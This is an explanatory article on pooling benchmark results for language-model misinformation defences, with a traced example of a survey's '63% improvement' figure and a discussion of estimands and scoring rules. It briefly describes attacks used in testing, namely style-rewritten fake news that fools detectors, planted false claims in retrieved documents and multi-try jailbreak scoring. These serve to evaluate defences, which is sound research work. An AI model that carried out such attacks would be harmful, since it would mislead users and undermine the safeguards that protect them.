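# Meta-analysis of misinformation defences for language models: combining and comparing results from different benchmark studies

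## What the benchmark studies report and what a meta-analysis does with them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes state falsehoods, repeat errors from their training text, and accept false claims from users or web pages. A mitigation method, or defence, is any change meant to reduce a model's false output or help it resist false input. The change can be to the model, its inputs, its decoding (the step that turns the model's probabilities into words) or its surroundings. Researchers usually test a defence in a benchmark study, where they score it on a fixed set of test items with a stated metric and publish the gain over a system without it.

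A meta-analysis statistically combines the numerical results of two or more benchmark studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) wrote the standard guidance, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. They give two reasons for pooling results that also apply directly to language models. Many studies are too small to be convincing alone, and a formal synthesis can measure how much apparently conflicting results really conflict. They also warn that a meta-analysis can seriously mislead if the analysts neglect flaws in the studies and differences between them.

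People outside research have simpler reasons to want a single figure. A developer choosing between adding a search engine and retraining a model wants to know roughly how much each helps without reading dozens of papers. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists legal compliance and user trust among the reasons for safety evaluation, and a case for either is easier to make with a single number. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a growing emphasis among policymakers and regulators on independent testing before deployment. A rule or purchasing contract based on such tests needs a threshold, and a pooled estimate seems a natural source for one.

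### The families of method

Surveys classify the methods differently, but most methods fall into seven families. The descriptions below draw mainly on *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026).

- Cleaner or uncertainty-labelled training data: developers remove errors from the training text, or mark the questions that a model cannot answer reliably and train it to reply "I don't know" to them.
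- Knowledge editing: engineers alter a small part of the model's internal parameters, or attach a separate memory, to replace a wrong or outdated fact without retraining the whole model.
- Retrieval: the system searches a document collection or the web and places the passages it finds in the prompt, so that the model can answer from them.
- Altered decoding: the software changes how it picks each next word, for example by comparing the probabilities from a strong and a weak model, or from late and early layers of one model.
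- Self-checking prompts: the model drafts an answer, receives an instruction to look for errors in it, and revises. In a variant, it produces several answers and the system keeps the one that recurs most.
- Adversarial training: developers train the model on deliberately misleading or manipulated inputs, together with the responses they want.
- Filters: a separate program checks inputs or finished answers for false claims, often against an outside source, and blocks or flags what fails.

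The families of defences overlap. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), for instance, introduces a training method that belongs to two of them because it teaches a model to check its own answers and to abstain when the check fails. The families also have different weaknesses. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), retrieval can be no better than the coverage and timeliness of its sources, while methods that generate several chains of reasoning can require a lot of computation. Measuring only the reduction in false answers leaves out that computation.

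### One benchmark result, taken apart

A headline such as "our method reduces false answers by 25%" depends on at least six choices, and on a seventh when someone is attacking the system. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports most of them. It tests unsafe requests rather than false claims, but involves the same kinds of choices. The researchers gave several models 250 unsafe queries from a test set called XSTest (the test items), first without any defence (the baseline) and then with each defence. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, itself a language model, which sorted the replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. The researchers also checked 200 randomly chosen labels by hand. Their metric was the acceptance rate, the percentage of unsafe prompts that a model fails to reject.

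Settings are the choices that remain once those five are fixed: the wording of the instructions, the amount of randomness in decoding, and whether the model may abstain. The adversary is a person or program that tries to make the defence fail, and many studies have none. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves adversarial testing out of its best-practice document on evaluations. Scores on ordinary questions and scores under attack therefore often come from separate lines of work.

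A gain can be expressed as a difference in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two need separating before any comparison. Suppose that a model gives false answers to 40% of all test questions without the method and 30% with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the relative change is a fall of 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. Both are correct, but the second sounds much larger. The invented figures below start from this case and change one component at a time. Every row except the one for the metric gives the false-answer rate, the share of all questions that receive a false answer.

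| Component changed | Without the method | With the method | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 40% | 30% | −10 | −25% |
| Model: a stronger one | 10% | 8% | −2 | −20% |
| Test items: harder questions | 60% | 54% | −6 | −10% |
| Metric: share of correct answers | 50% | 48% | −2 (a loss) | −4% (a loss) |
| Judge: counts vague answers as false | 46% | 39% | −7 | −15% |
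| Baseline: a rival method | 32% | 30% | −2 | −6% |
| Settings: both versions told to abstain if unsure | 33% | 29% | −4 | −12% |
| Adversary: user insists on a false premise | 70% | 65% | −5 | −7% |

The same method's relative gain ranges from 25% down to 6%, and under one metric it becomes a genuine loss. For example, out of 1,000 questions, the plain model might answer 500 correctly and 400 falsely, and decline 100. With the method, it might answer 480 correctly and 300 falsely, and decline 220. False answers fall by a quarter, but the user also gets answers to 13% fewer questions.

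Published studies report swings of this kind. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) tested several safety defences on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common human misconceptions. Scores improved on the multiple-choice version, but when the model had to write its own answers, a defence called RepBend reduced accuracy from 46% to 2%. A reader who saw results for only one answer format would misjudge the defence.

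Settings can matter almost as much. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put differently worded versions of the same factual questions to two models and classified the questions the models missed. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, they classed 2% of the missed questions as expressed uncertainty rather than confident error. When they added a fourth instruction, "If uncertain, say: I don't know", that share rose to 32%. Whether a paper's prompt invites such replies, and whether the paper counts them as false, can change its score more than many defences do.

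### Standard error and confidence interval

Even with every component fixed, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test set. The standard error measures how far a result would typically be from its true value for that reason alone. For a share *p* of *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A false-answer rate of 30% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The variances of two rates add, so the difference between 40% and 30%, each measured on 1,000 questions, has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or about 2.1 points.

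A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For the fall of 10 points, it runs from 5.8 to 14.2 points. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true difference. With only 100 questions, the same two rates would give an interval from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 23, so the data would be compatible with no effect.

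Both calculations treat the two runs as independent samples. Benchmark studies normally put the same questions to both systems, which tends to narrow the interval, but an outside reader needs question-by-question results to work out by how much. NIST, the US standards institute, analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a more elaborate statistical model and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026.

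### The steps of a meta-analysis

The quality of a meta-analysis depends mostly on what happens before any averaging. Deeks and colleagues open their statistics chapter with a section headed "Do not start here!".

The reviewers first choose a question specific enough for a set of studies to answer, such as "Does retrieval lower the false-answer rate of chat models on short factual questions, compared with the same models without retrieval?" "Do defences work?" would be too broad. They then search for studies, stating which databases and search terms they use, and apply inclusion rules written beforehand so that nobody can choose papers because of their results.

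Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed research on harmful output from language models in *Guardians and Offenders*. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for titles and abstracts that contained at least one term for language models and one for harm. The search returned 3,347 records. They removed 260 duplicates, used GPT-4-turbo to screen the remaining titles and abstracts, and discarded another 2,336 records. Four authors read the remaining 751 papers in full and kept 372. Lamba and colleagues used a similar process to narrow 157 articles to 30. The largest group they excluded was 58 articles whose full text they could not obtain, a reason unrelated to the articles' findings.

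The reviewers then extract the same facts from every included study: the components described above, the number of questions, and the number of false answers with and without the method. Many benchmark papers would make this difficult. If a paper reports only "a 25% improvement", the reviewers can't calculate a standard error from it and must ask its authors, make an assumption or leave the study out of the pooling.

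The statistics proper have two stages. In the first, the reviewers turn each study's result into an effect size, a number for the difference the method makes on a scale that all the studies share. In the second, they take a weighted average of the effect sizes:

pooled estimate = sum of (effect size × weight) ÷ sum of weights

The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so more precise studies count for more. For example, the study of 1,000 questions, with its fall of 10 points, can be combined with an invented study of 100 questions in which false answers fell from 50% to 30%. The second study's gain is 20 points, with a standard error of 6.8. A plain average of the two gains is 15 points. Weighting makes the larger study count about ten times as much as the smaller one and gives a pooled estimate of 10.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 14.9. The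 example uses percentage points because they are easy to follow, but Deeks and colleagues generally recommend ratios, which on average vary less from study to study. The example also assumes that both studies estimate the same true effect, which is not the case when true effects differ between studies (heterogeneity).

The last step is to check for bias, both in the studies themselves and in which results were published. A narrow confidence interval does not rule out bias, because it accounts only for chance. Cochrane tells its reviewers to assess the risk of bias even when the studies agree, since all of them may be flawed. Ten papers that use the same lenient judge could report similar gains that a stricter judge would not find.

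### How surveys and tallies differ from it

A narrative survey describes studies one by one and draws its conclusions in words. It can be careful and useful without being a meta-analysis, even when it rests on a systematic search, as the surveys by Zhang and by Lamba do. Zhang and colleagues report the number of papers by type of harm and technique. Lamba and colleagues compare eleven mitigation techniques, generally using one representative paper for each. They list a gain of 10 points in exact-match accuracy on one question set for retrieval, an edit success of 0.986 for knowledge editing, a win rate of 71% for AI feedback, and a fall in calibration error from 2.54 to 1.14 for confidence calibration. These numbers measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, warn that describing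 studies one by one can also give some findings more prominence than others without a good reason.

Another shortcut is to count the papers that report a gain. McKenzie and Brennan call this unacceptable when only statistically significant gains are counted. Two studies can find the same effect but be counted as one success and one failure because only the larger one reaches significance. Unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate, the chance of detecting a real effect this way shrinks towards zero as more studies are added.

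*Safety Context Injection* (2026) reports a result that such a tally would misclassify. The paper compares defences across only five families of attack and notes that its tests had limited power. One defence produced a statistically significant reduction in the rate of successful attacks, with a standardised effect of 1.46. In another comparison, toxicity fell with a standardised effect of 1.15, which is also large, but the result missed the usual threshold for significance, so a tally would count it as a failure.

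Counting results as gains or losses, regardless of statistical significance, is an acceptable fallback when papers report too little for a better method. It can indicate whether there is any evidence of an effect, but not how large the effect is. A claim about size, such as the "up to 63% improvement" that Liu and colleagues attribute to proactive defences, requires effect sizes.

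## Tracing one published figure, "up to 63% improvement"

Liu and colleagues surveyed what they call proactive defences, which aim to stop false content at its source through better training data, more reliable generation and inputs cleaned of manipulation. They contrast these with conventional methods, which detect and correct false content once it exists. In their abstract, they write that a "comparative meta-analysis" shows proactive strategies offer up to 63% improvement over conventional methods in preventing misinformation. They kept the claim when the survey appeared in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

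The introduction gives a range of 42–63% for the advantage of the best proactive strategies, so the abstract's figure looks like the top of that range. The authors say they map 127 techniques and draw on a meta-analysis of 48 benchmark studies. They also mention drawbacks: responses take 1.5 to 3 times as long, and results vary by 18–25% between subject areas. The baseline differs slightly, as the abstract compares proactive strategies with "conventional methods" and the introduction compares them with the narrower "conventional detection".

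Neither passage explains what improved by 63%. If the false-answer rate fell by 63%, a model that used to give false answers to 40% of questions would now give them to about 15%. If accuracy rose by 63%, a model that used to answer 50% of questions correctly would now answer 81.5% correctly. A reader can't tell whether the figure refers to one of these measures or to something else.

### What stands behind the meta-analysis

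The survey's preprint has no appendix and doesn't list the 48 studies. Liu and colleagues don't describe how they searched for studies or which ones they excluded. They define no common effect size and report no weights, pooled estimate or confidence interval. A meta-analysis depends on these details, so readers can't use the preprint to repeat the calculation or even confirm that it took place.

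The reference list doesn't identify the 48 studies in the meta-analysis. Several of its 77 entries are other surveys, descriptions of test sets, or technical reports on models such as Gemini 1.5. The total of 127 techniques is easier to accept, because one entry can cover many techniques. For example, one survey of prompting in the list catalogues 98.

Most of the text is a narrative survey in which each method gets a sentence and usually a percentage. Nine of the percentages are reductions in hallucination, the usual word for false content that a model makes up. The smallest is 14.6%, for a system that selects prompts automatically. The largest is 89.3%, for a method that withholds answers about biomedical concepts the model doesn't know well. The middle value is 42%. The nine come from different tests, so the middle value is not an estimate of anything, but the list does show that 63% is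 neither typical of the survey's own figures nor the largest of them. "Up to" must therefore refer to some smaller group of results, which the authors don't identify. (Even with a defined group, the largest of many results tends to overstate what a method will do next time.)

The ends of the range exactly match two results in the survey's passage on decoding. Liu and colleagues credit contrastive decoding with 42% fewer hallucinations on TruthfulQA and, in the next sentence, another decoding method with 63% fewer errors on medical questions. The range may join these two results, but the survey contains dozens of percentages, so the match could also be a coincidence.

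### The source cited for the range

Liu and colleagues cite *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) for the range of 42–63%. The paper surveys retrieval, one of the seven families of method. The July 2024 version is largely a technical guide to splitting documents into chunks, turning each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finding the chunks closest to a question and combining them with the model's own processing. It then covers uses such as translation and summarisation.

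That version doesn't compare prevention with detection, and neither 42% nor 63% appears in it as a gain. Its claim about false output is only that supplying relevant facts can reduce hallucination "to some extent". A much revised later version adds a chapter on evaluation, but that version cites work from 2026, so it can't have been the source for a survey published in 2025.

A mislabelled citation might explain part of the problem. The reference list contains two 2024 papers with a first author named Wu. "Wu et al., 2024b" is the retrieval survey, and "Wu et al., 2024a" describes SheepDog, a fake news detector that Liu and colleagues elsewhere credit with a 63% gain. Typing "b" instead of "a" would account for the upper end of the range, but not for the 42%. This is a guess that only Liu and colleagues could confirm.

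Other figures in the survey also change meaning between mentions. The introduction gives 79% as how often a certain kind of attack succeeds against commercial safeguards. A later chapter, citing the same paper, gives it as the share of commercial safeguards that the attack gets past. An attack that beats every product 79% of the time is different from one that always beats 79% of products. Likewise, the survey first gives 78% as the share of benchmarks with no measure of whether facts are still current, and later, citing a different paper, as the share with no such measure across languages. These inconsistencies don't prove the 63% wrong, but they are a good reason to check the survey's numbers against their sources.

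### Three methods, one number

Liu and colleagues credit three individual methods with a figure of 63%, and the figure means something different each time.

R-Tuning is one of the defences that use uncertainty-labelled training data to teach a model to reply "I don't know". According to the survey, it reduces hallucinations by 63%. The survey does not give the model, test set or baseline for this result, so a reader would have to search the R-Tuning paper for a pair of scores that produces it.

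The reader would also need to know how the researchers counted abstentions. Suppose the invented model, which answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 400 falsely, answers 450 correctly and 148 falsely after training, and declines the rest. False answers have fallen by 63% as a share of all questions. As a share of the questions the model chose to answer, they have fallen from 44% to 25%, a relative drop of only 44%. In the revised version of their retrieval survey, Wu and colleagues warn that a metric should not reward a system for refusing everything, and that one remedy is to report accuracy together with the share of questions answered.

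The survey credits ICD (induce-then-contrast decoding) with a 63% reduction in errors on medical questions. ICD creates a version of the model that is more prone to make things up, then steers the original model away from the words that version prefers. The ICD paper's abstract names two tests, TruthfulQA and FActScore, which breaks a long answer into single facts and checks each one. Neither is a medical test. A medical result could still appear elsewhere in the paper, but Liu and colleagues don't say where.

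The SheepDog figure is a 63% reduction in "fake news susceptibility". Here the published tables allow a closer check.

### The SheepDog result, worked from its tables

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) tested whether changing an article's writing style can fool software that detects fake news. SheepDog, the paper's detector, labels finished articles real or fake and does nothing to stop a language model from writing them. Its gain is over other detectors, so it can't show that prevention beats detection. Prevention and detection also have no outcome in common on which to compare them.

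The attack uses GPT-3.5, a language model, to rewrite the fake articles in the test set in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Detectors that had learned to associate a sober tone with truth then made many more mistakes.

SheepDog's training is meant to break that association. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article in a neutral tone and in a sensational one, and the training penalises the detector when it classifies a rewritten version differently from the original. GPT-3.5 also supplies reasons for distrusting the fake articles in the training set, such as a lack of credible sources, and the detector learns to predict them. The underlying model is RoBERTa, a small language model, so the baseline is RoBERTa trained in the ordinary way.

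Wu and colleagues report the F1 score. For the label "fake", F1 combines precision (the share of articles labelled fake that are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles that are labelled fake). The published score is the average of this F1 and the F1 for "real". The test sets hold equal numbers of real and fake articles, so random guessing would score about 50.

The first four columns of numbers below are for the attack just described. The fifth is the average gain, in points, over the best rival detector across this attack and three variants.

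| Dataset | RoBERTa | SheepDog | Gain in points | Relative rise | Average gain over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN (satire, hoaxes and propaganda) | 52.47 | 85.63 | 33.16 | 63.2% | 15.70 |
| PolitiFact (political news) | 76.17 | 80.99 | 4.82 | 6.3% | 2.59 |
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 71.00 | 74.45 | 3.45 | 4.9% | 2.77 |

The relative rise on LUN matches the survey's figure. We infer that it is the source, but Liu and colleagues show no calculation. The survey's wording also fits this rise badly, because the natural measure of susceptibility is how much a detector's score drops under attack. On LUN, RoBERTa's score drops by 29.65 points and SheepDog's by 7.41, a 75% smaller drop. The same calculation gives 34% on PolitiFact and 57% on GossipCop, so none of the three datasets gives 63%.

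The SheepDog paper's own use of percentages is also evidence against 63%. Wu and colleagues write that style attacks lower F1 by up to 38%, but they mean percentage points. The score of one model, LLaMA2-13B, fell from 70.97 to 32.64, which is a relative fall of 54%. Reported in percentage points, SheepDog's gain on LUN would be 33.

The 63% also depends heavily on choices within the LUN experiment. Each row below describes a change to the comparison and gives the resulting relative rise in F1, recalculated from the published scores.

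| Comparison on LUN | Relative rise in F1 |
|---|---|
| As above | 63% |
| Fake articles imitate *The New York Times* instead of CNN | 60% |
| LLaMA2, not GPT-3.5, supplies the rewrites and reasons for training | 56% |
| DeBERTa replaces RoBERTa, with and without the method | 55% |
| Training rewrites use only "neutral" and "emotionally triggering" tones | 46% |
| Best rival detector replaces RoBERTa as the baseline | 29% |
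| Real articles imitate *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer* | 29% |
| *The Sun* and the best rival together | 15% |

Changing the tabloid more than halves the gain. SheepDog scores slightly higher against the *Sun* version, but RoBERTa, the baseline, rises from 52.47 to 68.31. Most of the original 63% therefore comes from the baseline's poor score on one version, where it did little better than guessing.

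LUN's test set also comes from news sites that don't appear in its training set, and its satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinct style. Wu and colleagues suggest that SheepDog gains much more on LUN because these features lead ordinary detectors to rely on style. The gain on ordinary political news would probably be smaller than 63%. The PolitiFact gain of 4.82 points is a better guide, although it amounts to only about four more correctly classified articles in a test set of about 90.

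SheepDog still looks like a real improvement. It has the highest score on all three datasets under all four attacks, and its lead over the best rival is statistically significant in 11 of those 12 comparisons. Most of the benefit comes from the rewritten training articles. Without them, its F1 on LUN falls to 53.27, almost the same as RoBERTa's. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attack articles, so the detector may have learned to handle GPT-3.5's style in particular. The result with LLaMA2 makes this less likely, since F1 on LUN stays at 81.87.

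Liu and colleagues may also have judged the method too harshly. They write that this kind of training lowers accuracy within a subject area by 19%, but on unaltered articles SheepDog is more accurate than RoBERTa on every dataset: 88.44% against 88.00% on PolitiFact, 75.77% against 74.14% on GossipCop, and 93.05% against 82.53% on LUN.

### The authors' own caveat

The survey's closing statement of limitations is more careful than its abstract. In it, Liu and colleagues write that studies lack standard benchmarks and metrics, which limits any definitive conclusion about how well proactive strategies compare, and that relying on existing literature may have introduced biases or gaps. Earlier in the survey, they call for unified measures of how well proactive defences work. These points are right, and they are hard to reconcile with a single comparative figure.

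The survey also openly reports drawbacks. It reports that cautious refusal strategies lower helpfulness scores by 22% and that some adversarial training takes 3.8 times the usual resources. These numbers need the same checking as the others. The survey remains a useful overview of the available methods, however the 63% figure arose.

The abstract mentions computing costs and problems with generalisation, but not the missing benchmarks. People who find the paper through a catalogue or search engine will see the 63% and may quote it without reading the limitations section, where that caveat appears.

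### What a reader would need to reproduce the figure

The SheepDog numbers took only division to check, because Wu and colleagues printed the scores for each detector, dataset and attack. To do the same for an aggregate figure such as "up to 63%", a reader would need:

- A full statement of the claim: what improved, in which systems, against what baseline, and whether the change is relative or in percentage points.
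- A list of the included studies, with the search terms and the rules for leaving studies out. For this survey, the published ACL version (pages 18144–18155) is worth checking for a list or an appendix that the preprint lacks.
- The original pair of scores from each study, with and without the method, and the table or page they come from. A citation to another survey is not enough, as the retrieval survey shows.
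- The model, test set, judge and attack behind each pair, and the number of test items, which is necessary for a standard error.
- The treatment of abstentions, particularly for methods such as R-Tuning that work by teaching a model to decline.
- The formula that turns each pair into an effect size, the weight of each study, and the pooled estimate with its confidence interval.
- For any figure that begins with "up to", the name of the study that produced the maximum and the results of all the others.

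## Defining what is being compared

A claim that a defence reduces misinformation by some percentage needs a definition of misinformation, and researchers use the word for at least four outcomes. A model can state a falsehood that nothing in the conversation suggested, such as a wrong date for a treaty. It can repeat a falsehood from its prompt or from a retrieved document. It can write disinformation because a user asked for it. Finally, a model used as a fact-checker can misjudge other people's claims, such as by labelling a fake article as real or a real one as fake. Each outcome has its own benchmarks, which count different things.

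| Outcome | Example of a benchmark | One test item | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| States falsehoods unprompted | TruthfulQA | A question that invites a common misconception | Share of answers that are false (or truthful) |
| Repeats falsehoods from its input | The part of RGB, a test set for retrieval systems, that plants errors in the documents | A question with documents attached | Share of planted errors that the model detects or corrects |
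| Writes disinformation on request | The misinformation category of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | A request | Attack success rate |
| Classifies other people's claims | PolitiFact news articles | An article already known to be real or fake | F1 or accuracy |

A defence can improve one outcome and worsen another. Training a model to stick closely to retrieved documents will probably reduce the errors it makes from memory, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat a document's mistakes. Writing disinformation on request is a different kind of failure, because a model that does it well may have the facts right and be following instructions. Liu and colleagues make a similar division in *The Scales of Justitia*, listing factually incorrect content and vulnerability to adversarial attacks as separate risks.

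Two benchmarks with the same label may not measure the same outcome. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Among those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, many pairs ranked the models in almost unrelated orders, and some in partly reversed ones.

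A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept label did. Desai and colleagues distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, and free text scored by a language model. In a regression on both factors, shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

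BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is an example. When Desai and colleagues scored it by accuracy, it ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Many of its questions describe an ambiguous situation in which the right answer is that there isn't enough information, so a model can answer wrongly because of poor reasoning as well as bias. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between benchmarks with the same label may also mean that the concept has several parts. Misinformation is not one of their seven safety labels, but either explanation is a good reason not to pool studies just because they share a label.

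### Prevention and detection have no shared outcome

A claim that "prevention beats detection by X%" requires measuring both on the same quantity. Researchers usually measure prevention by how often a model answers their questions falsely, and detection by the F1 score on articles that other people wrote. Suppose a prevention method lowers the false-answer rate from 40% to 30%, and a better detector raises F1 from 60 to 75. Both are relative changes of 25%, but the two methods aren't necessarily equally good, because the false-answer rate is a share of questions and F1 combines precision and recall. For the same reason, the difference between the two figures isn't a meaningful percentage.

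Researchers could create a common outcome by placing the detector behind the model as a filter and counting the false answers that still reach the user. The invented model from the earlier example answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 400 falsely. If the filter blocks half of the false answers and a tenth of the correct ones, the user receives 200 false and 450 correct answers. With the prevention method from the same example, the user receives 300 false and 480 correct answers. A developer choosing between the two has to decide whether 100 fewer false answers are worth the loss of 30 correct ones.

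The comparison requires a new experiment. A detector's F1 on news articles is a poor guide to how many of a chatbot's own errors it would catch, because short answers look very different from articles. Published papers that test only one side of the comparison can't supply that measurement, no matter how many a reviewer collects.

### Scores as estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out when comparing two scores is meaningful. They write about attack success rates but say their argument also applies to other evaluations of generative AI.

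Suppose two methods score 0.65 and 0.40. Saying that the first method scored higher only describes one set of tests. Expecting it to do better on other items of the same kind is an inference from those tests to a wider population. Calling it the better method is an evaluation, which also assumes that the score measures what "better" ought to mean. Both the inference and the evaluation treat each score as an estimate of an estimand, the exact quantity in a defined population that the researchers want to know, so both are comparisons between estimands.

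Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of scores is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each score accurately measures its estimand.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that measures three-year survival. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would be absurd. Some patients die in the third year, so the new treatment would have an advantage unrelated to the drug. A larger trial would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. They think no reasonable medical study would make this mistake, but they find equivalents in well-known AI papers.

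Measurement validity can fail even when the estimands match, for instance if the judge makes more errors on one system's answers than on the other's. A definition can also be precise but unsuitable, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of defining an unsafe reply as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting score would not measure safety.

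The mix of test items is part of the estimand but is easy to overlook. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes success on a benchmark's own mix of tasks from success on a stated target mix, which analysts can estimate by reweighting results from the same run. For example, a model might give false answers to 10% of everyday questions and 60% of medical questions. Its false-answer rate would be 35% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 15% on a service where 90% of questions are everyday and 10% are medical.

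Comparisons between topics are riskier still. A defence may seem to work better on health than on politics only because the health questions were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a postgraduate test in the other. Comparing topics makes sense if both sets of questions come from what users actually ask, because the results then show how often the system fails on each topic in practice.

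### One sample or any of K

Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so the same question can get a true answer the first time and a false one the next. Researchers must therefore decide how many answers to collect for each item and how to combine them.

Let p be the probability that a single answer to a question is false. The probability that it isn't false is 1 − p. If the model answers K times and the answers are independent, the probability that none of them is false is (1 − p)^K. When an item counts as failed if any of its K answers is false, its failure probability is therefore:

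1 − (1 − p)^K

This grows quickly with K, even for a question that the model rarely gets wrong:

| False answers per single try (p) | Any of 10 | Any of 50 | Any of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two ways of provoking unsafe replies. The attack success rates were 0.31 and 0.89, and the original researchers concluded that the second method was more effective. But the first rate came from one reply per request, and the second from 392 replies per request, from which a program picked the most promising for the judge. In 392 tries, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival with three-year survival. The second method may still be more effective,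 but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

The choice of rule also changes how effective a defence appears. Suppose a defence halves p from 2% to 1% on every question. If each answer is scored separately, the failure rate falls by 50%. If one failure among 392 answers counts as an overall failure, the rate falls from 99.96% to 98%, a relative reduction of about 2%. A meta-analysis that took these two figures from different papers would appear to show a large difference in effectiveness between two defences, even though the difference came only from the scoring rule.

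A reviewer can't correct for this by putting a published average into the formula, because the formula applies to one item at a time. Suppose two models each answer falsely 20% of the time on single tries. The first always fails on one question in five and never on the rest, while the second has a 20% chance of failing on each question. Under an any-of-10 rule, the first model still scores 20%, but the second scores 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in tests with 100 requests. The single-sample rate stayed around 0.2 at most decoding settings, while the any-of-49 rate differed considerably across those settings.

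Single-sample scoring suits someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer, while any-of-K scoring suits a persistent adversary who needs only one success. Reviewers can have difficulty finding out which rule a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. In one paper, "Top-1" means that at least one attempt at a request succeeded, and in another it means the score of the single best attack across all requests. Without a log of the individual replies, outsiders often can't recalculate the score under a different rule.

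### A template for the estimand

Drug trials already have a standard format for defining what is being compared. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues, 2025) describes the five attributes in a 2019 international guideline: the population, the treatment, the variable measured in each patient, the summary measure that compares the groups, and a strategy for handling "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts that affect whether an outcome exists or how to interpret it, such as a patient stopping the drug.

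Abstention raises much the same problem for language models, since a declined question has no answer to check. As in the R-Tuning example, the size of a gain depends on whether researchers calculate the share of false answers among all questions or only among those the model answered. If they use only answered questions, they may also be comparing the models on different questions, because a model with a defence may not decline the same ones as the plain model.

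Benchmarks need some details that drug trials don't. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats each result as an observation that depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. For misinformation defences, a workable template has six parts:

- Model population: the models, versions and settings that the result is meant to cover.
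- Item population: the kinds of question or request, and the mix of topics.
- Adversary: whether anyone is trying to make the system fail and, if so, what they can change and how often they can try.
- Outcome: which of the four outcomes the study measures, what counts as false, and what happens to abstentions.
- Comparator: the system without the method, or a named rival.
- Aggregation rule: how many answers each item gets, and how these combine into a pass or a fail and then into a score.

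The two invented studies below both test a self-checking prompt, and both could appear under the headline "self-checking halves misinformation, from 20% to 10%".

| Part of the estimand | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Model population | Small open chat models | Small open chat models |
| Item population | 1,000 short factual questions | 1,000 short factual questions, each with a retrieved document |
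| Adversary | None | Someone who has planted a false claim in each document |
| Outcome | The answer is false; abstentions don't count | The answer repeats the planted claim; abstentions don't count |
| Comparator | The same model without self-checking | The same model with a warning that documents may contain errors |
| Aggregation rule | One answer per question | A question fails if any of 10 answers repeats the claim |

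Each study shows a fall of 10 points with a standard error of 1.6, so the usual formulas would give a pooled estimate of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.8 to 12.2. A test for heterogeneity would find none, because the two results are identical. Such tests compare only the numerical results, so they can't detect that the studies measure different things.

The two falls would mean very different things to a user. If all the questions in Study B were equally difficult and the answers independent, an any-of-10 rate of 20% would correspond to 2.2% for a single answer, and a rate of 10% to 1.0%, so the rate for someone who asked once would fall by about 1 percentage point. Rescoring Study B using only the first answer to each question would remove the difference in aggregation rule, but the planted claims and the stronger comparator would still make the studies differ. The researchers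 would have to run the test again to match Study A.

### Whether strict definitions leave anything to combine

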